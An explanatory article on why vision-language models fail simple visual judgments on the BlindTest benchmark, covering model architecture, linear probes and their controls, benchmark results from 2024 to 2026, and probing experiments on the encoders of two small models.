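# Why vision-language models fail simple visual judgments, and what probes of their vision encoders show

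## How a vision-language model answers a question about an image, and what a probe measures

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. VLMs can describe photographs, read invoices and interpret charts, and by 2024 the best scored above 90% on some tests of document and chart reading. The same models made mistakes on judgments most people find trivial, such as whether two circles overlap, how often two lines cross, or how many rows a grid has. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) collects seven such tasks in a test called BlindTest.

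Researchers can train a very simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers that the visual part of a VLM computes from an image. The probe often gives the right answer on the kind of image that the VLM as a whole gets wrong. This makes the VLM's mistakes puzzling, because the information seems to be in the model but unused. How far that conclusion holds depends on how a VLM works and on what a probe can show.

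### From pixels to an answer

For example, an image 384 pixels wide shows two filled circles, each 96 pixels across, with a gap of about 5 pixels between them. LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, a small open-weight VLM (anyone can download its parameters), is asked whether the circles overlap, yes or no. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues list the sizes at each stage of this model.

The software first cuts the image into crops and each crop into square patches. An image of this size produces three crops, each with 729 patches in a 27-by-27 grid. In a crop that shows the whole picture, a patch is about 14 pixels wide, so the gap between the circles is a third as wide as one patch.

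The patches go into the vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns an image into a list of feature vectors, usually one per patch. Here each vector has 1,152 numbers. The encoder is a transformer, a network that repeatedly updates each patch's vector using the vectors of all the other patches. By the last layer, the vector for a patch on the edge of one circle can therefore carry information about the other circle.

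The connector (also called a "projector", "adapter" or "merger") then converts encoder features into vectors the language model can take in. In this model, it turns the 1,152 numbers for each patch into 896. The first LLaVA model, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single trained matrix. Newer connectors often also reduce the number of vectors. For example, the one in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) is a two-layer network that compresses each 2-by-2 block of patch features into one vector.

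The language model then receives the converted image vectors and the question as one sequence. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) writes the input for LLaVA 1.5 as X = [E_A; E_T], which is 576 image vectors followed by one vector for each word or word piece of the question. At the last position, the language model outputs a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the answer "Yes" or "No" is selected using these probabilities. The language model contains more than 95% of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5. The image vectors do not correspond to words, so none of them is the vector for a word such as "gap".

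Each position in the language model takes in information only from itself and earlier positions. When the image comes first, the question therefore cannot change the image vectors, even inside the language model, and later positions must extract the relevant information from them. Putting the question first lets it affect the image vectors, but *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports that this order lowers accuracy, and attributes the loss to the model making too little use of a question that is now far from the answer.

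### Encoders and late fusion

Most vision encoders are trained before they are added to a VLM. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that an image and its matching text get similar vectors. SigLIP also learns from image–text pairs, but its loss scores each pair separately as a match or a mismatch. DINOv2 learns from images alone. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compares VLMs built on each of the three. Developers mostly prefer encoders trained with text because those trained on images alone can be slow to train as part of a VLM. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) found this with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, even though DINOv3 excelled at purely visual tasks.

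However it was trained, the encoder normally finishes its work before any part of the model has processed the question. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues call this late fusion and suspect that it causes some of the errors. If the model processed the question first, it might extract the relevant part of the image, such as the strip between two circles, more accurately. This explanation can be tested with a classifier that receives only the encoder's output. If the encoder loses the gap between the circles because it runs without the question, the classifier should fail to detect the gap too.

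The term has other uses. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) uses it to describe the training schedule. Late fusion trains a language model on text and adds images afterwards, while early fusion mixes them from the first step. The paper's early-fusion models still have a separate pretrained encoder, which processes the image without the text. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) classifies LLaVA as early fusion because image and text vectors meet before the language model's first layer. For probes, only the order of computation matters. A few designs change that order. For example, the encoder in *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) takes the question as an input.

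### Where the answer can get lost

For the two circles, there are four places where the right answer can go missing:

- The vision encoder never represents the fact. An image with the gap and an image without it produce practically the same vectors, and no later part can tell them apart.
- The connector drops it. The encoder's vectors differ, but the conversion removes the difference. LLaVA-OneVision's connector keeps one vector per patch, whereas the one in Phi-3.5, another small VLM, turns 2,880 patch vectors into 757, which leaves more room for such a loss.
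- The language model does not use it. The image vectors carry the gap, but the positions that produce the answer never collect it, or something else outweighs it.
- The model cannot turn it into the right word. The result has reached the answer position, and the output still does not follow it.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example of visual information being lost inside the language model. It tests two Qwen models on images altered so that the true count of something differs from the familiar one, and examines the cases where the models gave the familiar count. In 49.8% of these cases for the 3-billion-parameter model, and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model, a probe at some middle layer assigned the true count a probability above 50%. Later layers then favoured the familiar count.

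A single model can fail at different stages, and these failures need different fixes. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) asked VLMs to match a marked item in one image to one of four candidates in another. When the matching items were exact copies of a shape, the result of the comparison reached the answer position, but the output did not use it. When they were corresponding parts of different objects, the image vectors contained the information, but it never reached the answer position.

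Telling these cases apart requires the model's internal vectors, which the makers of proprietary models do not publish. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) therefore probes only open-weight models and tests GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models by their answers alone. In some new models, the route is also more complicated than the list suggests. Qwen3-VL takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them, through extra connectors, to the first three layers of the language model. A probe on the main connector's output misses the information that passes through the extra connectors.

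### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on a model's frozen features to test whether a given fact can be read from them. "Frozen" means that training changes the probe and leaves the VLM alone. For a yes/no fact the usual choice is logistic regression. If **h** is the feature vector of an image, the probe computes

p(overlap | **h**) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + b))

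where **w** is a list of weights, one per feature, and b is a constant. Training on labelled images sets **w** and b. With 1,152 features that makes 1,153 numbers to learn. For questions with more than two answers, such as zero, one or two crossings, the probe has a row of weights for each answer and picks the one with the highest score.

An encoder gives many vectors per image and this formula takes one. Pooling solves the mismatch by averaging the features of all patches into a single vector, which discards much of the information about location. It has a further consequence that is easy to miss. Since the probe is linear, the score of the average equals the average of the patch scores:

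**w**·(1/N) Σ **h**ᵢ + b = (1/N) Σ (**w**·**h**ᵢ + b)

A pooled linear probe scores every patch by the same rule and averages the scores, so it cannot compare one patch with another. If it detects an overlap, either the encoder has already compared the patches, or some simple total over them indicates the answer.

A probe's accuracy is meaningful only on held-out images, which were not used to train it. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) uses 200 images for its probes, each in an original and a perturbed version. A feature vector typically has around a thousand numbers, so with this few examples a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of the training images perfectly, even a nonsensical one. The study trains on four fifths of the images, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has been the test set. It always keeps both versions of an image on the same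 side of the split.

The score also has to be compared with chance, which is 50% for a yes/no question if both answers are equally common. Often they are not. BlindTest draws its circles at sixteen spacings, with the circles overlapping at five and exactly touching at one. A model that always answered "No" would score about 69%, or 63% if touching counts as a yes.

### Direct readout without training

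A direct readout is any answer computed from encoder features without the language model. A linear probe is one kind, but some readouts need no training at all. Fu and colleagues use one for a task in which the first image has a marked point and the second has four candidates, A to D. They take the feature vector of the patch at each point and compute the cosine similarity between the reference **r** and each candidate **c**,

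cos(**r**, **c**) = **r**·**c** / (|**r**| |**c**|)

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The candidate with the highest value is the answer. Since there is nothing to fit, nobody can object that the readout learned the task from its training labels.

This readout also has the advantage of being given the points' locations, while the VLM has to find the dots and read the letters. Zhang calls such readouts privileged and contrasts them with input-matched probes, which get only the positions the model itself answers from. The difference between the two can be large. When the reference and the correct candidate are pixel-for-pixel copies, a privileged comparison gets nearly everything right already at the encoder's output, and Zhang concludes that it then measures the input rather than the model.

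### What success and failure prove

A successful probe shows only that a fact is decodable, meaning that a stated kind of readout can recover it from the features. The language model has no access to the probe's weights and may have no equivalent of them. The comparison between probe and VLM is also uneven, because the probe for the two-circle task was trained on 8,880 labelled images of circles and the VLM had to answer without such training. Testing whether a VLM uses a decodable fact requires other experiments, such as replacing the image with a blank or altering the features and checking whether the answer changes.

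A probe's failure proves even less than its success, because the features may still determine the answer. Suppose one feature held the horizontal offset of the second circle from the first, in pixels. Circles 96 pixels wide on the same horizontal line overlap at an offset of 40, but not at −120 or 120. A linear probe on that feature can split the number line at only one point, so it gets at least one of the three cases wrong, even though the offset determines the answer. A probe with one hidden layer could get all three right.

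Pooling can also hide information. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) cautions that poor results from its probes on averaged features do not prove that the patch vectors lack the information. *Grid2Matrix* avoids this problem by training a small convolutional network on the encoder's output, so the probe keeps track of where things are. Fu and colleagues point out that the language model might still use features on which their readouts fail, by applying a different algorithm.

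*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) compares the accuracy of probes with that of the models to distinguish "perceptual" from "cognitive" failures. Its probes are linear and read averaged features. When such a probe fails, the cause could be a perceptual failure or the wrong kind of probe, so a diagnosis of perceptual failure is doubtful.

### Control tasks and shuffled labels

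A more powerful probe misses less, but its high accuracy may reflect the probe's own learning more than anything the model has computed. The pixels of an image also contain the answer, and a large enough network trained on them would find it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation keeps all the information in its input, an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

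Their remedy comes from research on text. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word recurred, so "dog" might count as a preposition throughout. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang's results for three probes, in per cent and percentage points:

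| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform about the same on the real tags. But the 1,000-unit probe does almost as well on nonsense tags, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3%.

The usual control for an image probe is to shuffle the labels among the images and train the probe again. Suppose a probe scores 98% on 1,000 test images, half of them with overlapping circles, and 51% after shuffling. Its selectivity is 47 points, and the 51% is within the margin of about 3 points around 50% expected by chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that on a two-way task with sequence models, probes scored at least 99.97% with the real labels and between 49.8% and 50.2% with shuffled ones.

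The two controls test slightly different things. Words recur in the test text, so a probe can score well by memorising their labels. The test images are new, so even a huge probe should score at chance on them once the labels are random. Shuffling therefore shows the baseline score of the whole procedure, including any gain from uneven classes or from picking the best of many layers, but it is a weak check on how much the probe can learn by itself.

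Control tasks also have critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, making it the least selective of those compared, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The study questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's own data somewhat support this doubt. The same linear probe was more selective on ELMo's second layer than on its first (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

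Neither control detects a probe that relies on the wrong cue. Two circles cover about 7% less of the canvas at BlindTest's deepest overlap than they do when apart, and under 1% less at its shallowest. A probe could in principle use the total filled area to pass every test above without any feature that represents overlap. Varying the size of the circles, as BlindTest does, makes that cue much less reliable.

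## Seven tasks with lines, circles and grids: the BlindTest results

A high score on a test with images does not prove that a model sees well. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues cite earlier research that found the picture unnecessary for 42.9% of the questions in MMMU, a widely used set of college-level questions with pictures. Some answers can be inferred from the question's wording or the answer choices, and a model may have memorised others from its training data.

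Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues wanted to test vision separately from language skills, and were inspired by optometrists' eye exams. They didn't use existing eye charts because the charts are on the internet, so models may have been trained on the answers, and because GPT-4o did very well on them in preliminary trials, including on the Snellen chart with its rows of shrinking letters. Eye charts usually show single symbols with clear space around them. The team therefore expected models to have trouble when shapes are close together, overlap or cross, and built seven tasks around such cases.

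### How the tasks work

A program generates every BlindTest image from a list of settings, so the right answer is certain. The images were not online before the test came out. Each model answers two differently worded questions about each image, and its accuracy is the average over both.

| Task | Images | Possible answers | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings of two lines | 1,800 | 0, 1 or 2 | 33.33 |
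| Two circles | 768 | yes or no | 50.00 |
| Circled letter | 312 | a letter of the string | 5.77 |
| Overlapping circles or pentagons | 480 | 5 to 9 | 20.00 |
| Nested squares | 120 | 2 to 5 | 25.00 |
| Rows and columns of a grid | 264 | 22 grid sizes | 4.55 |
| Paths on a subway map | 180 | 1, 2 or 3 | 33.33 |

These image counts are from the tables in the study's appendix. The main text lists 1,248 images of circled letters instead of 312, and splits the 768 two-circle images into three groups of 224, which total only 672.

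Each image in the line task looks like a small chart with a blue line and a red line. Each line consists of two straight segments that join three points, at the left edge, in the middle and at the right edge. The program picks the height of each point at random from 12 levels, but never gives both lines the same height at any of the three positions. It generates 600 images with no crossings, 600 with one and 600 with two. One of the questions is "How many times do the blue and red lines touch each other?" Because both lines bend at the same horizontal position, comparing their heights at the three positions is enough to count the crossings. The lines cross in the left or right half exactly when the line that is higher at one end of that half is lower at the other end.

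The two-circle task uses solid circles of equal size, each between a seventh and a quarter as wide as the image. The gap between them ranges from −0.25 to 0.5 circle diameters in steps of 0.05, where a negative gap means an overlap. Combining 16 gaps, four diameters, four orientations and three image sizes gives 768 images. The two questions are whether the circles overlap and whether they touch. The correct answers differ when the gap is exactly zero, because the circles then touch without overlapping, although Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues describe their paired questions as equivalent. Always answering "No" would score about 66%, averaged over the two questions.

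In the third task, a red oval surrounds one letter of a string and the model has to name the letter. The strings are "Acknowledgement", "Subdermatoglyphic" (17 letters with no repeats) and "tHyUiKaRbNqWeOpXcZvM", a random string used to measure how much knowing the word helps. The program circles every letter in turn, in two fonts and with three oval thicknesses.

Two of the tasks involve counting shapes. In one, five to nine circles, or pentagons in half of the images, overlap in two rows like the Olympic rings. In the other, two to five squares are nested without their edges touching, and each is 75% as wide as the square around it.

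The grids have between 3 and 10 rows, and the number of columns is the same or differs by one. Half the grids are empty, and the other half have a random English word in every cell. An answer is correct only if both the row count and the column count are right.

The subway maps have four stations, A to D, one at the middle of each edge. The program draws coloured paths between them on an invisible 18-by-18 grid. A path moves one cell at a time and keeps its direction with a probability of 0.33, so most paths zigzag. One, two or three paths leave each station. The model has to count the single-coloured paths that connect two given stations, and there is always at least one.

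### The scores of 2024

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested four commercial models that ranked near the top on established benchmarks at the time. They used the developers' programming interfaces because some chat websites gave worse results. The accuracies in per cent:

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line crossings | 41.61 | 66.94 | 43.41 | 75.36 | 56.84 |
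| Two circles | 75.91 | 93.62 | 86.46 | 90.82 | 86.70 |
| Circled letter | 74.23 | 83.29 | 72.06 | 87.88 | 79.36 |
| Overlapping circles | 41.25 | 20.25 | 29.79 | 66.46 | 39.44 |
| Overlapping pentagons | 20.21 | 24.17 | 1.87 | 77.71 | 30.99 |
| Nested squares | 55.83 | 87.08 | 65.00 | 92.08 | 74.99 |
| Grids | 39.58 | 39.39 | 36.17 | 74.26 | 47.35 |
| Subway paths | 53.19 | 53.13 | 31.11 | 58.19 | 48.90 |
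| All | 50.23 | 58.48 | 45.73 | 77.84 | 58.07 |

The overall figure is an average of eight rows because circles and pentagons have separate rows. The four models average 58.07% and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reaches 77.84%, while random guessing would give 24%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues compare these scores with an expected human score of 100%, which they assumed rather than measured. The assumption is plausible for such simple images.

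GPT-4o's 75.91% on the two-circle task is worse than it looks, because always answering "No" would score only about ten points lower. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 1.87% on pentagons, far below chance, because it tended to undercount.

Strong performance on more complex tests did not carry over to BlindTest. GPT-4o had beaten Gemini 1.5 Pro on seven established benchmarks but scored eight points lower on this one. Eight open-weight models did no better than the commercial ones. The best of them, a LLaVA-OneVision model with 72 billion parameters, averaged 45.92%, about the same as Claude 3 Sonnet.

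### Where the errors fall

On lines and circles, the models made more mistakes as the shapes came closer together. Most did worst on line images without a crossing, and they sometimes reported a crossing even when the lines were far apart. Errors with circles were most common around the point where the circles just touch, although GPT-4o still made mistakes when the gap was half a diameter wide. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "No" whatever the gap, so it did worst on circles that overlapped, while the others leaned towards "Yes".

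When the models named the wrong letter, it was usually next to the right one. When the "m" in "Acknowledgement" was in the oval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "e" 20.83% of the time, and for the "n" it answered "t" 27.08% of the time. All four models could spell out the whole string with the oval in place, so they could read the letters, but they could locate the oval only roughly.

The models also made a different kind of error, merging the oval with the letter. Gemini 1.5 Pro read some circled "a"s as "@", and GPT-4o often answered "o" whatever the letter was. Using a real word instead of a random string helped only a little. Average accuracy was 88.06% for "Acknowledgement", 75.25% for "Subdermatoglyphic" and 74.79% for the random string. GPT-4o did better on the random string than on either word.

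When counting the rows and columns of a grid, the models were often off by one or two. On average, they got 34.37% of empty grids right and 60.33% of grids with a word in each cell. All four models did better with words, GPT-4o improving from 26.13% to 53.03% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 59.84% to 88.68%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that tables with text are more familiar to the models, since tables in documents are rarely empty. The words may also help more directly, by giving the model something different to name in each cell. The grid lines are equally visible in both versions, so the difference has little to do with how sharply the model sees them.

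On average, the models were better at counting columns (70.53%) than rows (60.83%), but most of this difference comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, which scored 74.65% on columns and 42.19% on rows. GPT-4o was better at counting rows.

The subway maps became much harder with every added path. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 93.33% right when one path left each station, 58.33% with two and 22.91% with three, which is below the chance level of 33.33%.

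### The Olympic-logo bias

All four models counted five overlapping circles correctly at least 83% of the time. This looks like a skill until one checks the images with more circles. The share of images with six to nine shapes for which each model answered "5", in per cent:

| Shape | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 13.54 | 99.74 | 64.32 | 15.89 |
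| Pentagons | 5.47 | 10.94 | 5.73 | 10.16 |

There are 192 such circle images and two questions for each, so 99.74% means that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "5" in 383 of 384 cases. The tendency to answer "5" nearly disappears with pentagons, which are in the same arrangement but do not resemble a famous logo. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues conclude that the models are biased towards the five rings of the Olympic logo.

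Gemini's bias toward answering "5" accounts almost exactly for its overall score on circles. One image in five has five circles, so a model that always answered "5" would score 20%, and Gemini scored 20.25%. The four larger LLaVA-OneVision models and InternVL-2, another open-weight model, scored 20.00%. That is consistent with always answering "5", but always answering 6, 7, 8 or 9 would give the same score.

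The logo explains fewer of the other commercial models' errors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "5" for fewer than a sixth of the larger groups of circles and still miscounted many of them. Replacing the circles with pentagons lowered average accuracy from 39.44% to 30.99%, so the models have trouble with overlapping shapes even when the shapes are not circles like the logo's.

### What the controls rule out

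Low image resolution is not the main problem. The program draws most tasks at two or three sizes, and the larger images hardly changed the scores on lines and circles. Some scores did improve with size. When one circle was above the other, GPT-4o's score rose from 82.03% at 384 pixels to 89.84% at 769, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted overlapping shapes better in larger images. Enlarging an image also preserves its proportions, so a narrow gap remains the same small fraction of the picture.

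Poor contrast is another possible cause. The original circles are magenta and blue, and Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also tried red with black, yellow with green, and dark grey with light grey. They regard the effect as small, but all three new pairs gave better scores than the original. Red with black raised GPT-4o from 76.10% to 86.91% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 90.93% to 96.72%. Colour does not explain the failures, but the original colours seem to make the task somewhat harder. Thicker lines around the nested squares raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by five points and lowered GPT-4o's by six, so thin lines are not a general explanation either.

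The orientation of the circles affected accuracy. At 769 pixels, GPT-4o was right 89.84% of the time when the circles were one above the other and 70.70% when they were on a diagonal, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro did best on the diagonals. Since the gaps were the same and different orientations were hard for different models, the difficulty must come partly from the models.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested whether the models had misunderstood the question. They first compared its two wordings, which gave similar results on the circled-letter task. They then tried other prompting methods on the two-circle task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91.66% with the ordinary prompts, 77.93% after seeing two example images with their answers, and 90.53% with a more elaborate method called meta-prompting. GPT-4o scored 72.69%, 68.00% and 65.62% with the same three methods. The team infers that the models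 already understood the questions. The lower scores are weak evidence for this, because the new methods may have confused the models in some other way.

The BlindTest researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write code to redraw six images from each task, instead of answering in a word or number. The drawings had roughly the right layout, but often the wrong number of shapes or crossings, and circles that should have been apart touched. So the errors are not limited to one form of answer. The researchers judged the drawings by eye and reported no scores for them.

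Lack of practice might be the problem, since few training images come with questions about whether two circles overlap. The team trained Bunny, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on between 10,000 and 100,000 two-circle images. Its accuracy on the overlap question started at 17.1% and never rose above 36.8%, even though the model fitted its training images almost perfectly. This is weak evidence about whether practice helps, because the training may have gone wrong. Accuracy below 50% on a yes/no question suggests that many answers were unusable, and after training on 50,000 images the model sometimes produced no answer.

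Reasoning at length before answering did not help. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning first, averaged 71.59%, while the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 72.75%. The gap was wider on line crossings, at 77.50% against 85.44%. QVQ, an open-weight reasoning model, scored 11.65 points lower than its ordinary counterpart, Qwen2-VL. In the published examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Thinking misses some of the circles or paths in its written reasoning, then gives much the same answer as the ordinary model. Further reasoning in text cannot recover visual details that never made it into the text. These results are for early reasoning models and may not hold for later ones.

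### More space between the shapes

The most informative control was to ask the same questions with the shapes farther apart. If a model fails because it cannot count to nine or does not understand "circled", extra space should make no difference.

With three spaces between neighbouring letters, Claude 3 Sonnet gained 21 points at identifying the circled letter and GPT-4o gained 13. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 95%. The extra space removed most of the confusion about position but not the confusion about shapes. In its 40 remaining errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named a neighbouring letter 12 times, merged the oval with the letter 13 times, and answered "g" for "q" 15 times.

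The effect was even larger for counting. As the shapes moved apart, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 66% to 100% on circles and from 78% to 100% on pentagons, and Claude 3 Sonnet gained 91 points on pentagons. For these two models, the test rules out an inability to count that far and a misunderstanding of the question. It doesn't rule these out for GPT-4o, which gained only 22 points on pentagons, or for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which still had trouble with more than six shapes however far apart they were. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues attribute Gemini's errors to its bias toward answering five.

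One experiment simplified the subway maps by making the paths straighter. When the probability that a path continued straight rose from 0.33 to 0.9, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about 30 points and GPT-4o gained 2. On the easiest of these maps, with one path per station, three models scored between 95% and 99%. Straighter paths also cross less often, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of turns from that of crossings.

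The models still have trouble with exact positions when shapes are close together or overlap, and these controls don't show which component is responsible. The vision encoder may blur the positions, or the language model may fail to use them. A comparison within the LLaVA-OneVision family suggests the language model is at least partly responsible. The 0.5-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions have the same type of vision encoder, a SigLIP model with 400 million parameters, but the small version averaged 18.82% on BlindTest and the large one 45.92%. On circled letters, they scored 9.78% and 44.71%. The larger language model evidently makes better use of similar image features, but the small version may also be worse at following instructions, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues therefore trained probes on the encoders of two small models.

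### BlindTest scores since 2024

Newer models do much better. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists BlindTest scores on its page for the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, next to scores on BabyVision, a 2026 test of basic visual skills that young children have:

| Model | BlindTest | BabyVision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75.8 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.5 | 22.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.5 | 18.6 |
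| Qwen3.5-122B | 96.7 | 40.2 / 34.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.9 | 44.6 / 34.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 97.0 | 38.4 / 29.6 |

At 97%, little of the original gap is left. However, these are a developer's own figures, and its prompts and scoring may differ from those of the 2024 study. The code that generates the images has also been public since the test came out, so anyone can produce unlimited labelled images of overlapping circles and train a model on them. The scores don't show whether this happened, but BlindTest's images can no longer be assumed to be new to the models.

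Small models still do poorly on these tasks. As of April 2026, Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind*, a web page that collects scores from papers, lists 61.9 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, 45.4 for InternVL3.5 of the same size and 40.2 for GPT-5 Nano. If these second-hand figures are right, the last two do worse than GPT-4o did in 2024.

The BabyVision column suggests that a model can do well on BlindTest without having mastered elementary vision. The three Qwen3.5 models get nearly everything right on BlindTest but less than half right on BabyVision. Three leading commercial models also score below half on BabyVision, according to Alibaba Cloud, with 49.7 for Gemini 3 Pro, 34.4 for GPT-5.2 and 14.2 for Claude Opus 4.5.

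*Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) applies 20 tests from human cognitive research to VLMs (also commonly called MLLMs, for multimodal large language models). Progress on these tests is uneven across model families. Gemini's average score rose from 17.4% with 2.5 Pro to 54.0% with 3.1 Pro, while Claude Sonnet's rose only from 20.1% with 3.5 to 24.7% with 4.6. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% on one test and 0% on another.

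### What newer models still miss

Two tests from late 2026 include GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions about images, chosen to be easy for people. Each question had to require the image, and three annotators had to answer it correctly and independently within 60 seconds, without special knowledge. GPT-6 Astra got 65.6% right, ahead of Qwen-3.8-Max with 63.9%, and the weakest of the eight models got 24.0%. A question counts as solved if at least one of three attempts is correct, so the scoring is more lenient than BlindTest's average accuracy.

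On the skills closest to those in BlindTest, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 84.0% of the line-tracing questions and 92.6% of the grid-recognition questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 28.0% and 54.3%. There are only 25 line-tracing questions, so each is worth four percentage points, but the two models are 56 points apart. The improvement on these skills therefore extends beyond BlindTest's own images.

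Counting remains the weakest skill, with no model solving more than 27.5% of the counting questions. One question asks how many rings in a picture have exactly the same colour as a marked ring. The answer is 106, but GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 in its three attempts, and other models' answers ranged from 16 to 171. BlindTest never uses more than nine shapes, so failures of this kind are weak evidence of whether a model could now count overlapping circles. The question is probably not easy for people either, since they would have to count nearly two rings per second to finish within a minute.

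Leading models also still tend to give the familiar answer. In one image, a speech bubble contains the nonsense word "cirto". GPT-6 Astra and three other leading models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in every attempt. Gemini 1.5 Pro made a similar error when counting circles, giving the number in the Olympic logo instead of the number in the image.

HumanSightBench differs from BlindTest in how its questions were selected. BlindTest uses settings chosen in advance, with no images removed. Su and colleagues removed questions that existing models already answered reliably, so the rest are hard for models by design. GPT-6 Astra's score of 65.6% therefore does not mean that it fails at a third of everyday visual tasks. Su and colleagues do not name the models they used for this selection, and they say its effect on the ranking is unknown. The annotators could also zoom into the original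 images, whereas some of the models received resized versions.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests inferences that people make at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone chasing a bus stops running. Its 522 tasks consist of 288 images and 234 videos. Twenty people averaged 93.1%. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, and most scored below 40%.

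GPT-6 Astra also took the test without the images and videos. This is a blind baseline, in which a VLM answers with the image removed or replaced by a blank. It scored 6.6%, and 2.4% on the still images, so the tasks cannot be solved from the questions alone. Answers are much easier to guess on BlindTest, because most of its tasks have only two to five possible answers.

For this test, Guo and colleagues discarded any task whose answer becomes obvious from a sharp close-up of the right part of the image. That rule would have excluded BlindTest's two-circle task, because a close-up of the gap answers it immediately. The 53.6% therefore doesn't measure how well GPT-6 Astra sees simple shapes.

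Yet many of the failures still seem to start with perception. Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of 8,573 wrong answers to perception, 41% to inferring things that the image does not show, and only 5% to faulty logic. They define perception broadly, to include judging sizes, telling which way someone faces, and recognising a person's role. Misjudged size and fit account for 62% of the failures on tasks about what is physically feasible. Judging whether a car fits into a parking space requires comparing two lengths, which is similar to judging the gap between two circles. But the wrong answer could look the same whether the encoder lost the lengths or the language model failed to use them.

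## Probing the encoders of two models that fail BlindTest

In an early version of their study, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggested that the models' vision may be "blurry", so that the models miss the narrow space between two letters or the place where two circles meet. In the version they published at the Asian Conference on Computer Vision in 2024, they proposed late fusion as an explanation for the errors on circles.

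Neither version includes a probe. The team ran probes later, and the results led it to blame the language model instead. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues state this new diagnosis in the title of a short workshop paper, *Vision language models fail to translate detailed visual features into words*.

### How the experiment worked

The team chose the two smallest models it had tested, LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 billion parameters and Phi-3.5 with 4.2 billion. Both do badly on BlindTest, where random guessing would average 24% over all tasks. Phi-3.5 averages 29.01%, and the version of LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B used in this experiment, one of two, averages 23.03%.

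Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues give two reasons for choosing these models. The models use the two most common kinds of encoder, SigLIP and CLIP, so the results should apply to most VLMs. And if the encoders of such small models contain the necessary information, the encoders of larger and commercial models probably do too.

The probes cover two of the seven tasks, counting the crossings of two lines and judging whether two circles overlap. The team considered these the simplest tasks. The first has only three possible answers and the second has two. The team generated 11,100 images of circles and used 8,880 to train the probes, 1,110 to choose the best version and 1,110 for the final test. It also generated 6,300 images of lines, spread evenly over the distances between the lines, and used 4,410, 945 and 945 for the same three purposes.

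For each image, the team took the feature vectors of all patches just before the connector and averaged them into one vector. LLaVA-OneVision cuts the three image sizes into 3, 10 and 17 crops respectively, with 729 patches per crop, so the largest images have 12,393 patch vectors. Their average is a vector of 1,152 numbers. Phi-3.5 produces five crops of 576 patches each, and its averaged vector has 1,024 numbers.

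The team then trained a logistic regression on the pooled vectors, with a penalty on large weights. It repeated the procedure with the connector's output, where the pooled vectors have 896 numbers for LLaVA-OneVision and 3,072 for Phi-3.5.

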